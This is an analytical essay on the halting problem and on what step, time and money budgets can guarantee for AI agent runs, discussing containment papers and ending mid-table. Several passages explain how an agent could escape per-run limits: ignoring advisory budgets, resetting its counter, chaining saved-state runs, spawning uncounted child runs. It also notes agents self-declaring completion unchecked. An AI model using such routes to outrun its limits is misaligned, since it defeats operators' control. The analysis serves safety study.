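# Resource limits as an answer to the halting problem: what step, time and action budgets settle for delegated AI runs, and what they leave open

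## The halting problem and the step limit

The halting problem is the question of whether a given computer program, started on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. No algorithm can answer it correctly for every program and every input. Recent arguments about AI agents use this result from computability theory. These agents are programs in which a language model repeatedly chooses a step, calls other software to carry it out, and reads the result. A delegated run is one execution of an agent on a task someone has given it, without anyone directing the individual steps. If the agent can write and execute its own code, no general method can predict whether the run will end.

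Engineers have long answered the halting problem by giving a run a budget and stopping the run when the budget is gone. The budget is a fixed allowance of steps, time, money or some other resource, and the moment of stopping is the cutoff. A proof of a few lines shows that this method works, that it assumes little about the program, and that it provides little information about the task.

It is easy to tell whether many programs will stop. A program that prints a line and ends will stop, while one that only repeats itself will run forever. Harder cases can look just as simple. One such program checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists, is false. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted the conjecture since the eighteenth century. Pérez-Acle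 (2026) uses a version of this program as an example in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* and notes that no counterexample is known below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>.

A short proof shows that no general method can decide whether a program halts. Suppose a procedure H takes any program and any input and always reports correctly whether the program halts on that input. We can then write a program q that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. If H reports that p halts, q loops forever. If H reports that p doesn't halt, q stops at once. When q runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H reports about it. H is wrong about q, so no such H can exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question like this undecidable, meaning that no algorithm always ends with the right answer.

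Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found that Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit for the argument, contains neither the argument nor the word "halt". Turing designed his machines to print digits forever, and one problem he proved undecidable was whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar argument in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in print in 1958. Lucas, in *The origins of the halting problem*, also questions the usual attribution. But the printing and halting problems translate easily into each other, and Hamkins and Nenu think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit.

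Watching a program run can prove that it halts, but not that it will run forever. A program that is still running after a year might stop later. Pérez-Acle compares this to waiting for a kettle to boil.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to almost any question about what a program does. Rice's theorem covers properties that some programs have and others lack, and that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property. One example is whether a program accepts at least one input. Whether two programs always give the same answers is a closely related undecidable question.

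The proof starts with a program g that has the property and assumes that a program which runs forever in silence lacks it. (If the silent program has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.) For any program M and input w, we can build a new program that first runs M on w without showing anything and then, if M halts, behaves like g. The new program has the property exactly if M halts on w, so a checker for the property would solve the halting problem. Pérez-Acle applies this construction to code that an AI assistant submits for execution, where behaviour means the sequence of visible actions. So any rule about visible actions that permits some programs and forbids others has no checker that always finishes with the right verdict.

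### From halting to harm

The best-known use of these theorems against AI safety is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues imagine a best case in which somebody has written, in a precise programming language, a perfectly reliable set of strategies for keeping a machine from hurting people. Such a scheme needs a function Harm(R, D), which reports whether program R will harm humans when it runs on input D, and a function Control(R, D), which blocks R if Harm returns true and lets it run otherwise. The researchers then ask whether anybody could write Harm.

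To show that nobody can, Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program with two instructions:

```
HaltHarm(M, w):
    run program M on input w
    harm humans
```

M runs in isolation, so it can do no harm by itself. The second instruction runs only if the first finishes, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if M halts on w. A perfect Harm function, applied to HaltHarm, would therefore determine whether M halts on w, for any M and w. No algorithm can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

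The theorem so far applies to programs in general. To extend it to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence, a machine that far surpasses the best human minds, must be able to simulate any program, and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. They also consider avoiding the problem by building only restricted kinds of programs. Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, succeeds on restricted programs such as those for train scheduling. They reject this approach for superintelligence because the problems people would want it to solve, including epidemics and climate change, do not fit within the restrictions. They argue that only approximation remains in practice, with an error rate that can be made as small as one likes but never zero.

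That conclusion depends on a demanding definition. A machine counts as containable only if the control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it act whenever it would not. The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that refuses every program it cannot prove harmless. Such a checker never lets a harmful program run, but it also refuses some harmless ones.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied within weeks of publication. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), dated 25 February, accepts the mathematics, which it traces to Rice, but disputes how far the result applies. The theorem rules out any single procedure that works for all programs, whereas engineers study particular programs and choose which ones to build. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and ends, for example, is predictable. Similarly,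 no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs, since its makers could design it not to. The response adds that a complex program may still be hard to predict in practice, even where no theorem rules prediction out.

I think the reply refutes the claim that safety is mathematically hopeless, but how reassuring it is for a delegated run depends on what the agent is allowed to execute.

 

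Pérez-Acle starts from an assistant that writes small programs and submits them to a gatekeeper, so no engineer has selected the programs that need checking. He also simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction is rare among them. It comes from programs built to defeat the checker. The Cambridge argument is therefore strong for ordinary code and weaker where the code's author, human or machine, might be trying to defeat the check.

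### A counter around the program

Another reply asks nothing of the program and restricts how long it may run. Put it inside a second program, a wrapper, that counts:

```
counter = 0
while counter < T and the program has not finished:
    run one step of the program
    counter = counter + 1
stop
```

The wrapper always stops, provided that each single step ends. Its counter starts at 0 and goes up by 1 with every pass through the loop, and a new pass begins only while the counter is below T. The wrapper therefore makes at most T passes, and since each pass ends, the whole run takes a finite time. This argument doesn't depend on what the program does, so it holds for the Goldbach search and for HaltHarm as well as for a program that prints one line. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes making a guaranteed halt of this sort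 a requirement for AI models themselves.

Rice's theorem does not rule out deciding whether a program stops within T steps, because it covers only properties on which programs with the same outputs for the same inputs must agree. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses a "slow copy" to show that stopping within T steps is not such a property. If a program halts on some input within T steps, a copy that wastes T steps before doing the same work gives the same outputs but never halts within T steps.

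*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves the same result for agent software. In its loop, an agent attempts a task and a separate checker judges the outcome, up to a declared maximum of m attempts. The paper shows by induction on the attempt counter that the loop ends after at most m attempts, with the same proviso that each call to the agent and each call to the checker must itself end. This condition holds trivially for an abstract machine, where a step is one elementary operation. For an agent, a step may be a request to a remote server that never replies, in which case the counter stays at its old value while the wrapper waits. A step limit therefore needs a time limit inside each step. The proof also relies on no other instruction changing the counter, so the program under the limit must not be able to write to it.

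The argument carries over to resources that steps consume in unequal amounts. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives the condition: if every step costs at least some fixed minimum c, and nobody refills the budget B, then the number of steps N satisfies

N ≤ ⌊B / c⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. An agent with five dollars, whose every step costs at least one cent, takes at most 500 steps. If some steps are free, or if the budget can grow during the run, the bound disappears.

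A cutoff does not reveal whether the original program would have halted, because the wrapper tests only whether it halts within T steps. The program might have finished at step T + 1 or run forever. For example, the Goldbach conjecture remains open whether the search is cut off after a million steps or a billion.

Stopping also does not show that the agent finished the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their loop with a simple worker program that repaired one defective record per attempt, under a ceiling of ten attempts. With ten defective records, it completed the job in ten attempts. With twelve and with sixteen, it stopped after ten attempts, as the theorem requires, with the job incomplete. While they were preparing the paper, another loop used its whole allowance on every run and stopped at the limit without accomplishing anything, because the agent process it called was returning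 empty output. No record showed this.

Stopping before the limit doesn't show that an agent has finished its task either. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an agent framework that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in August 2026. The framework's documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration", meaning that the agent reports that it is done and no independent check follows.

### Kinds of budget, and who keeps them

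A step budget counts passes through the loop. In agent software, one pass usually means that the model chooses what to do next and other software carries it out, so a hundred steps may take a minute or a day. A time budget counts elapsed seconds and is the only kind that keeps running down while the agent waits for a reply. A token budget counts the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, on which providers base their prices, and a money budget counts the total charges. An action budget counts what the agent does outside its own memory, such as payments, deletions and messages.

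A limit on one resource or type of action can leave others unlimited. An agent allowed only one step can still delete everything in a directory if that step runs a script, and a ten-dollar cap on model use does not limit the size of a bank transfer. Developers often set only some of the limits. Microsoft's Agent Framework limits iterations per request, according to Bhardwaj and colleagues, who found no documented limit on tokens or clock time that would stop a run in advance. The DeepSeek framework caps the number of rounds and leaves token, price and time budgets for later.

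The proof also requires something outside the agent to count the steps and stop the run. Software outside the agent applies an enforced limit whatever the agent does, while a stated limit is one the operator tells the agent about and asks it to respect. Current products include both kinds, sometimes from the same company. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes an advisory token allowance that the model sees as a running countdown, so that it can prioritize and finish its work in an orderly way. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many developers, states in its reference that such a setting "does not enforce a hard cap".

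Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, a guide in Anthropic's Claude Cookbook, describes an enforced limit. The operator sets a maximum cost for a session, the platform adds up the token cost of all its threads, and the session pauses when the total reaches the cap. The operator can then raise or remove the cap. This is convenient, but the bound on N doesn't allow such refills, so the guarantee covers the session only up to the next increase.

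The wrapper proof does not cover a limit that is stated but not enforced. It relies on a loop condition that checks a counter, whereas an agent that only knows about a counter can pass T and carry on. A countdown is still useful, because an enforced cutoff with no warning may catch the agent halfway through a piece of work. The danger is that a stated limit is easily mistaken for an enforced one. When Bhardwaj and colleagues audited their own work, they found six cases in which they had declared a bound in a readable place but enforced it nowhere, including one in the hypothesis of a proposition.

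If the limit is enforced, every step ends and the agent cannot change the counter, then the cutoff is certain, but the run can still do harm before it. For example, if M halts after a thousand steps, HaltHarm with a limit of a million steps reaches its second instruction with almost the whole budget left. Work can also continue after the cutoff, because a new run can pick up the task where the old one left it, with the counter back at zero. A run can also start or schedule child runs, whose steps its own counter does not count.

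## Proofs about a single run with a limit

A limit makes some unanswerable questions answerable. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever issue a command to delete a file. But an algorithm can always determine whether a given program, on a given input, will issue such a command within T steps. It runs the program in a simulator with no connection to real files and checks whether the command appears before the program stops or reaches the limit. The simulation always ends because it runs for at most T steps.

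The method works for any event that the simulator can recognize in the record of a run, such as the program issuing a delete command. An event like "harms someone" must first be defined in terms of commands and data. The simplest version of the problem is to decide whether the program halts within T steps, which computer scientists call the bounded halting problem.

### The cost of checking T steps

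Simulating T steps takes at least about T steps of work, but a cleverer checker can sometimes do less. Reading a program of fifty instructions with no loops is enough to show that it stops within fifty steps. A simulator can also stop early if a deterministic program, one whose next step depends only on its present state, returns to an earlier state, because the program will then repeat the same steps forever.

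No shortcut works for every program, however. Suppose a checker D takes a program, an input and a limit T, always reports correctly whether the program halts within T steps, and never needs more than T/10 steps itself. We can then write this program:

```
q(p):
    use D to check whether p, given its own text, halts within T steps
    if D reports yes: loop forever
    if D reports no: stop
```

When q runs on its own text, D is wrong whichever answer it reports. If D reports yes, q loops forever. If D reports no, q stops after the T/10 steps that D needed and a few more, which is well under T, so no such D can exist.

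The argument resembles the proof for the halting problem, but it rules out only a fast checker. If the checker simulates all T steps, q has used up its T steps by the time the checker returns "no", so the answer is correct.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns turned this argument into the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. They let the limit grow with the input length n, according to a function f(n) that a machine can compute quickly enough. In its modern form, the theorem shows that machines can solve some problems in time proportional to f(n) log f(n), but not in time that grows more slowly than f(n). For example, some problems need more than about n steps but no more than about n². The extra factor of log f(n) arises because the simulator has to count steps as well as run the program.

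Textbooks also classify bounded halting as complete for exponential time if T is written in binary. The time is exponential in the length of the question. The number 1,000,000 takes 20 binary digits, and a 21st digit allows limits of up to about two million. Each added digit makes the question one symbol longer and doubles the possible simulation time.

"Complete" means that every problem solvable in exponential time translates quickly into a case of bounded halting. The translated question is whether a machine that solves the problem accepts the input within the machine's maximum running time. Even a huge time limit takes few digits to write down, so the translated question stays short. A method that answered all bounded halting questions in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the question's length) would therefore solve all these problems in polynomial time, which the time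 hierarchy theorem rules out.

If T is instead written in the question as a row of T strokes, the same simulation takes only polynomial time, because the question is now as long as the run, but the amount of work has not changed. In practice, checking one run of T steps on one known input takes roughly as much computation as the run itself, which is feasible for a million steps but not for 2<sup>100</sup>.

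### Replies from the outside world

An agent doesn't know its whole input in advance. It reads files, web pages and server replies as it goes, and its next step depends on them. To prove that a run will never issue a delete command, a checker has to follow the program through every reply that might arrive. One yes-or-no observation gives two cases, two observations give four, and 100 observations give

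2<sup>100</sup> ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>

cases. A computer that checked a billion cases a second would need about 40 trillion years.

Most replies contain more than one bit. With an alphabet of 128 characters, there are 2<sup>7000</sup> possible messages of 1,000 characters. Many agents also choose their words partly at random, so the same observations can lead to different actions. Each random choice adds branches, as each observation does.

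The number of cases can be much smaller for a particular program. If the program ignores a reply, both branches lead to the same state and the checker needs to follow only one of them. Formal verification tools use this kind of shortcut to handle large groups of states together. Once somebody has found a bad case, a single simulation with the same replies is enough to confirm it. But a proof that no bad case exists has to cover every case, and no known method avoids exponential growth for every program.

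Testing a random sample of cases takes less work than testing them all, but it proves less. If one case in a thousand leads to the delete command, 5,000 random tests have only about a 0.7% chance of missing it. If the command follows only one sequence of 100 replies, a million tests will almost certainly miss it. That might be acceptable if replies arrived at random, but someone who controls a web page that the agent reads can choose the reply.

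A checker can list every possible reply without a model of the outside world, because only certain symbols can come through the connection. The list will include replies that never occur, such as a bank's server reporting a balance of minus a trillion dollars, and the checker would reject a program that misbehaves only in that case. To exclude such replies, somebody has to write a model of the bank, and the proof then depends on that model being right.

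Even a complete list of replies doesn't show what a command does after it leaves the program. The simulation can show that the agent will delete directory 7, but not that directory 7 holds the only copy of a hospital's records. Other people and programs also change the world between the simulation and the real run. The limit makes questions about commands decidable, but deciding questions about their consequences also requires an exact model of the environment.

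### Does a guaranteed halt make alignment decidable?

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, base a much broader claim on guaranteed halting. Their article appeared in *Scientific Reports* in May 2025, following the preprint of 2024. They represent human values by a judge, a function J(i, o) that returns 1 if the output o is acceptable for the input i, and 0 if it is not. An AI model M is aligned if

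J(i, M(i)) = 1 for every input i.

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is aligned. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network is not an arbitrary program. It has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of simple operations and always halts. If its input is L bits long, a checker can run the network on all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs and pass each result to the judge. That procedure always ends with the right answer, so alignment is decidable for this network.

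Melo and colleagues call the procedure intractable. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so there are 2<sup>784</sup> possible images. They suggest that a checker could go through regions of the input space instead of single inputs, because common networks act as simple linear functions within each region.

They also propose a filter that avoids the search. The judge checks each output while the system is in use, and the filter replaces any rejected output with a harmless dummy. The combined system then satisfies the judge by construction. It runs more slowly, and the dummy outputs may make it less accurate. The model has to halt for this to work, because the judge can't check an output until the model has produced it.

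The filter shifts the difficulty to defining the judge, which Melo and colleagues acknowledge is the main practical problem. They also acknowledge that the same technique could produce a provably misaligned system, and stress that a guaranteed halt makes alignment decidable but does not guarantee that the system is aligned. They say the article rephrases established theorems and offers no empirical contribution.

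For agents, Melo and colleagues suggest a global execution counter or an internal parameter that eventually forces the model into a final state it can't leave. They want few enough final states, perhaps 32, for human specialists to examine each one. They also anticipate the objection that real computers have finite memory, so their behaviour is decidable anyway. A memory of a million bits has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible states, and they propose a bound such as 2<sup>80</sup> instead. But a machine running a billion steps a second would still take about 38 million years to run 2<sup>80</sup> steps, so a useful limit for an agent has to be far smaller.

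The published article adds a formula for discouraging long runs:

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t).

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that rises with the running time t and eventually exceeds every possible reward. One suggested cost is αe<sup>βt</sup>. With α = 1, β = 0.01 and no reward above 100, the cost exceeds every reward after about 461 steps. The preprint described such a penalty only in words.

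Melo and colleagues' penalty only makes continuing score lower on U than stopping, although they present it as a mathematical guarantee of halting. The system will stop only if it actually maximizes U, is able to stop, and can avoid further penalties by stopping. The first condition is doubtful because their main concern is models that pursue something other than the specified objective. The penalty is therefore more like a stated limit than one enforced by a counter outside the model.

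### One fixed bound and some finite bound

The decidability claim also needs more than a guaranteed halt. A short program shows why. Take any program M and write:

```
Probe(n):
    run M for n steps
    if M has halted: output "bad"
    otherwise: output "good"
```

Probe halts on every input, because it runs M for only n steps. It outputs "bad" for some n if and only if M halts. An algorithm that could take any program that always halts and decide whether all its outputs are good would therefore solve the halting problem. So a guaranteed halt does not make alignment decidable when inputs can be of any length.

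Probe causes trouble because its runs, though all finite, get longer without limit as n grows. If one limit of T steps applies to every run, the problem disappears. A program can read at most T symbols of its input in T steps, so a checker only has to consider finitely many combinations of those symbols. The example network in Melo and colleagues has such a limit because its input length and amount of computation are fixed.

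Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes a related objection about the size of the machine. The preprint replies to Melo and colleagues using a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. The theorem concerns first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every object is related to some other object". A structure is a collection of objects with relations between them, and Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can decide whether a statement is true in every finite structure, or even list all the statements that are.

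The proof turns a machine M into a logical statement that describes a finite grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each cell of M's memory. The statement specifies the first row, gives the rules that lead from each row to the next, and requires a halting state in some row. If M halts, the record of its run is a finite grid that fits the statement, and if M runs forever, no finite grid fits. An algorithm that could tell whether any finite structure fits a given statement would therefore solve the halting problem.

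Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether a safety property holds for one fixed finite machine. But no algorithm can settle this for all possible finite machines together. In the preprint, Gumbau Mezquita argues that advanced AI would need the wider guarantee, because a system that modifies itself could become any of these machines.

Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. A checker can determine whether a program misbehaves within a million steps on a given input by simulating those steps. If the question is whether the program misbehaves after some finite number of steps, the checker has no bound to use. This is the halting problem in a slightly different form, since every program that halts does so after some finite number of steps.

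An operator who enforces a limit T needs to answer only the fixed question. This remains true if the agent modifies its own code, as long as the new code runs under the original counter, because the simulator executes the steps that rewrite the program like any others. Trakhtenbrot's theorem becomes relevant if the agent can keep moving to larger machines or obtaining larger budgets, because then no single T covers everything it may do.

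Gumbau Mezquita also argues that the fixed case can take too much computation to check, using chess as an example. A chessboard allows roughly 10<sup>44</sup> positions, so perfect play is computable in principle, but no computer can search them all. The preprint classifies chess on boards of any size as complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. That holds for versions with a polynomial cap on the number of moves, but without such a cap the game is complete for exponential time, like bounded halting.

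The preprint's most practical objection is that if a verifier approves any system that behaves correctly on a known, finite set of inputs, somebody can build a system that behaves correctly on those inputs and badly on all others. Checking every L-bit input would defeat this trick, but nobody can do that when L is 100, so real verifiers check samples. Keeping the sample secret makes the trick harder, but the sample can still miss a rare fault.

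Checking also takes time, and an agent that rewrites its code and keeps working runs unchecked code until the verifier finishes. Gumbau Mezquita notes that only pausing the agent prevents this. If the verifier checks by simulating T steps on a computer of the same speed, checking a single case takes about as long as the work it is meant to approve.

### No formula for a long enough limit

An operator might want a T large enough that the cutoff never interrupts a program that would have finished. No algorithm can compute such a limit from the program's length. The limit is one of the simple examples of uncomputable functions that Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver game to give in 1962.

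The game uses Turing machines, the simple abstract computers usually used to state results in computability theory. It covers every machine that has n internal states and reads and writes only 0s and 1s. Each machine starts on an endless tape of zeros, and those that run forever don't count. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any remaining machine takes before it halts. This number is finite because there are only finitely many such machines.

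If an algorithm could compute S(n) for every n, it could also be used to decide whether these machines halt. It would be enough to run an n-state machine for S(n) steps, since any machine still running after that would never halt. A computable upper bound on S(n) would also work. Because no algorithm can decide halting for all these machines, every computable function falls below S(n) for some n, and no computable rule that sets step limits from program size can give every halting program enough steps to finish.

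The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fifth is 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that runs for that many steps in 1989, but nobody could rule out another that runs longer and then halts.

The proof covers 181,385,789 machines and establishes whether each one halts. Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, verified the whole argument. The general methods all failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps, so running it would not have shown whether it halts.

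Six states allow vastly longer runs. Blanchard and colleagues report a six-state machine that halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. This number is a tower of powers (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Other six-state machines raise open mathematical problems. Antihydra, for example, halts only if a certain sequence of whole numbers at some point contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones, and nobody has proved whether this ever happens.

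A machine with 25 states can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If someone knew S(25), running this machine for that many steps would in principle settle the conjecture. Knowing a limit that never cuts off a successful search would therefore make it possible, in principle, to settle famous open problems, which helps explain why engineers can't calculate one.

### Most programs stop quickly or never

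The busy beaver machines are extreme cases, and an operator may be content with a limit that works for most programs. Calude and Stay's *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* offers some support for such a limit. It assumes that running times follow a computable probability distribution. For any k, one can then calculate a time T such that a program still running at T has a probability below 2<sup>−k</sup> of ever halting.

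This result depends heavily on its assumption. The probabilities of all running times add up to 1, so the total probability of very long times must be small. If the distribution is computable in the required sense, an algorithm can find a time beyond which only a small probability remains. The calculation doesn't show that the programs people actually run follow such a distribution.

Calude and Stay also give an argument that doesn't start from a probability distribution. If a program of N bits halts, a slightly longer program can count its steps and print the total, so the running time has a description of about N bits plus a small constant. But most large numbers have no description much shorter than their digits. A program that has run for a very long time can therefore halt only at one of the rare times that have a short description.

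Calude and Stay prove that if a program of N bits has not stopped by step 2<sup>2N+2c+1</sup>, where c is a small constant, it can stop after that only at a time that has a short description. The share of such times shrinks towards zero as the period after this threshold gets longer.

However, a small share of possible stopping times isn't the same as a small probability of stopping. Each program that halts has just one stopping time, and it may be one of the rare ones, as it is for the busy beaver machines. The result supports the view that very late stops are exceptional, but it doesn't give the chance that a particular agent's script will finish given another hour.

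The threshold is also far too large to use. Calude and Stay point out that it grows exponentially with program length. With N = 100 and c = 2, it is 2<sup>205</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>61</sup> steps. A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture takes 3,484 bits on one natural choice of machine, which is less than half a kilobyte, but waiting for its threshold is impossible in practice.

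The threshold also depends on the choice of machine. Calude and Stay note that a machine could be built to run the search when given a one-bit program, which would make the threshold artificially small. Another machine could spend a vast number of steps simulating each step of the original program. They therefore ask for an "honest" machine, whose step count neither overstates nor understates the work done. An agent's software may fail this test badly because its steps vary so much in length.

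### Trying larger and larger limits

When nobody knows how long a task will take, an operator can start with a small limit and double it after each failure. Suppose a task needs 1,100 steps. The operator tries limits of 1, 2, 4 and so on, starting the program afresh each time. All the attempts up to a limit of 1,024 fail, and together they cost

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 steps.

The next attempt has a limit of 2,048 and finishes after 1,100 steps. The total is 3,147 steps, about 2.9 times as many as a single run with a sufficient limit would take.

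If a task needs n steps, all the attempts together take fewer than 3n. The last failed limit is less than n, and the failed limits add up to less than twice the last one, so the failed attempts take fewer than 2n steps. The successful attempt takes n more.

If a program never stops, doubling the limit after each failed attempt goes on forever, so the operator still needs a ceiling on the total number of steps. With a ceiling of 10,000, the strategy covers tasks of up to 4,096 steps. Failed attempts up to that limit use 8,191 steps in total, and the remaining 1,809 are too few for any task that the earlier attempts couldn't finish.

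The calculation assumes that every attempt needs the same number of steps. An agent built on a language model may need 1,100 steps on one attempt and 1,500 on another, so the factor of three is only a guide for such agents.

Some tasks can give a partial result when time runs out. In the early 1990s Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein distinguished interruptible algorithms from contract algorithms. An interruptible algorithm has a usable answer whenever somebody stops it, and the answer tends to improve with time. For example, a program might keep improving a delivery route and store the best one so far. A contract algorithm needs its time allowance in advance. It might divide ten minutes among several stages of planning and have no usable answer if stopped after six.

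An interruptible algorithm therefore suits an enforced cutoff at an unknown moment, while a contract algorithm also needs to be told its limit. Doubling can turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The operator runs it with allowances of 1, 2, 4 and so on, and keeps the result of the latest completed run. The worst case is an interruption just before a run ends. After 4,094 steps, for example, the run with an allowance of 2,048 is one step short of finishing, so the saved result comes from the run with an allowance of 1,024. The total time is therefore at most about four times the allowance of the run that produced the saved result.

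These calculations count only the steps that failed attempts waste. They assume that a failed attempt has no external effects, meaning changes outside the program's own memory. Suppose the task that needs 1,100 steps includes a payment at step 3. The attempts with limits of 1 and 2 stop before the payment, but each of the ten attempts with limits from 4 to 2,048 makes it, so the customer pays ten times. The task still finishes after 3,147 steps, as calculated.

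## Proofs about many limited runs and runs that start others

A program restarted from the beginning repeats the steps it has already run. If each run saves its work, the next run can continue from there. If a task takes 1,100 steps and each run is limited to 120, of which loading and saving take 20, a program that starts over each time never finishes, while one that saves its state completes 100 steps of the task per run. It finishes in the eleventh run, after at most 1,320 steps in total.

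The limit of 120 steps still holds for every run, but it no longer limits the length of the task. The same method can split a task of a million steps across 10,000 runs, or an endless task across an endless series of runs.

### A computation in instalments

The construction works for any program M and any input w. It needs storage that outlasts a run and some way to start the next one, such as a scheduler. Each run executes this code:

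```
Instalment:
    load from storage what M needs for its next k steps
    run M for up to k steps
    if M has halted: stop
    otherwise: save the changes, schedule another Instalment, stop
```

The operator chooses k so that loading, running, saving and scheduling together take at most T steps. M's memory may grow without limit, so a run can't always load all of it. The run only needs the cells it uses, and k steps use at most k cells, because a Turing machine uses one cell per step and then moves to a neighbouring cell. The storage system has to mark the current position itself, because if the run had to read the position as a number, that number would get longer as the memory grew and eventually take more than T steps to read.

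A new run starts only if M has not yet halted, so the chain of runs ends if and only if M halts on w. An algorithm that could decide for every such chain whether it ends would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists, even though each run stops within T steps.

The same applies to harm. HaltHarm is the program that runs M and then harms people. If M takes 1,000 steps to halt, HaltHarm can't reach its second instruction in a single run of 120 steps, but it gets there in the tenth run if it runs in instalments of 100 steps.

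Checking each run separately doesn't solve this. A checker that allows for anything the storage might contain has to consider a state in which M is about to halt. A run that starts from that state does harm, so the checker rejects the code, even if M never halts and so the chain never reaches that state. To accept the harmless chains and reject the harmful ones, the checker would have to determine which stored states will occur, which would require solving the halting problem.

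Real storage is finite, so a deterministic chain of runs without other input must either end or return to an earlier stored state and go on forever. Whether it ends is therefore decidable in principle, but with only 1,000 bits of storage, following the chain until it ends or repeats a state could take about 10<sup>301</sup> runs.

A cap on the number of runs is much more practical. If a chain may contain at most R runs of T steps each, it takes at most RT steps in total. The count must be kept outside the state that each run saves, or a faulty run could reset it to zero.

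### A language model in the loop

Language models already work this way. A model writes one token at a time and might never produce the token that ends its reply, so the surrounding software cuts the reply off after a fixed number of tokens. Each call to the model therefore ends. Melo and colleagues point out that an agent program can make these calls inside a loop, and nothing then guarantees that the loop ends.

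Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved how much such a loop can compute. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, such as 4,096 tokens. If it always gives the same output for the same input, it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Such a machine can't even check whether the brackets in a text of arbitrary length match. Schuurmans added an external memory of unlimited size and a short loop:

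```
repeat:
    fetch the next prompt from the memory slot "op"
    if it is the word "halt": stop
    fill in any stored values that the prompt refers to
    send the prompt to the model
    carry out the changes to memory that the reply specifies
```

The reply also puts the next prompt in "op". The model thus acts as a processor, with prompts as its instructions.

Schuurmans used this loop to simulate U<sub>15,2</sub>, a Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. It is universal, so it can simulate any other Turing machine given a suitable description on its tape. Each state has its own prompt. In state A, for example, the machine leaves the current symbol unchanged and moves one cell to the right. It then goes to state B if the symbol was 0 and stays in A if it was 1. The loop inserts the current symbol into the prompt, and the model's reply gives the symbol to write, the direction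 to move and the next state. The memory stores the position on the tape, so the prompts stay short however long the tape becomes.

Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 cases. Schuurmans tested all 29 on Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, with random choices switched off, and the model gave the right reply each time. By induction, the loop matches the Turing machine at every step. The code around the model only matches simple text patterns and adds or subtracts whole numbers, which finite automata can also do, so it could not have supplied the universality by itself.

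For some starting memory, the loop will therefore search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Every call to the model is short, but the loop reaches "halt" only if the conjecture is false.

The proof doesn't show that agents are good at long computations. Schuurmans describes the model's behaviour as brittle. Some other models failed, and Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably handle instructions of the form "if, then, else". But an agent that can execute code can write an ordinary program that saves its state and schedules the next run, instead of simulating a Turing machine through prompts.

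*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that ordinary text generation is enough for universality. This is a stronger claim than Schuurmans's result, which the paper describes as weakened by its reliance on external software to interpret the model's replies.

### Runs that start several others

A chain adds one run at a time, but a run can also start several child runs. Suppose every run has a limit of 1,000 steps and starts three children before it stops. Ten generations after the first run, the total number of runs is

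1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3<sup>10</sup> = (3<sup>11</sup> − 1) / 2 = 88,573.

If each run uses its full limit, they take about 88.6 million steps, although no run has exceeded 1,000.

| Generations after the first run | Runs in the latest generation | Total runs | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 243 | 364 | 364,000 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 88,573 | 88,573,000 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 5,230,176,601 | about 5.2 trillion |

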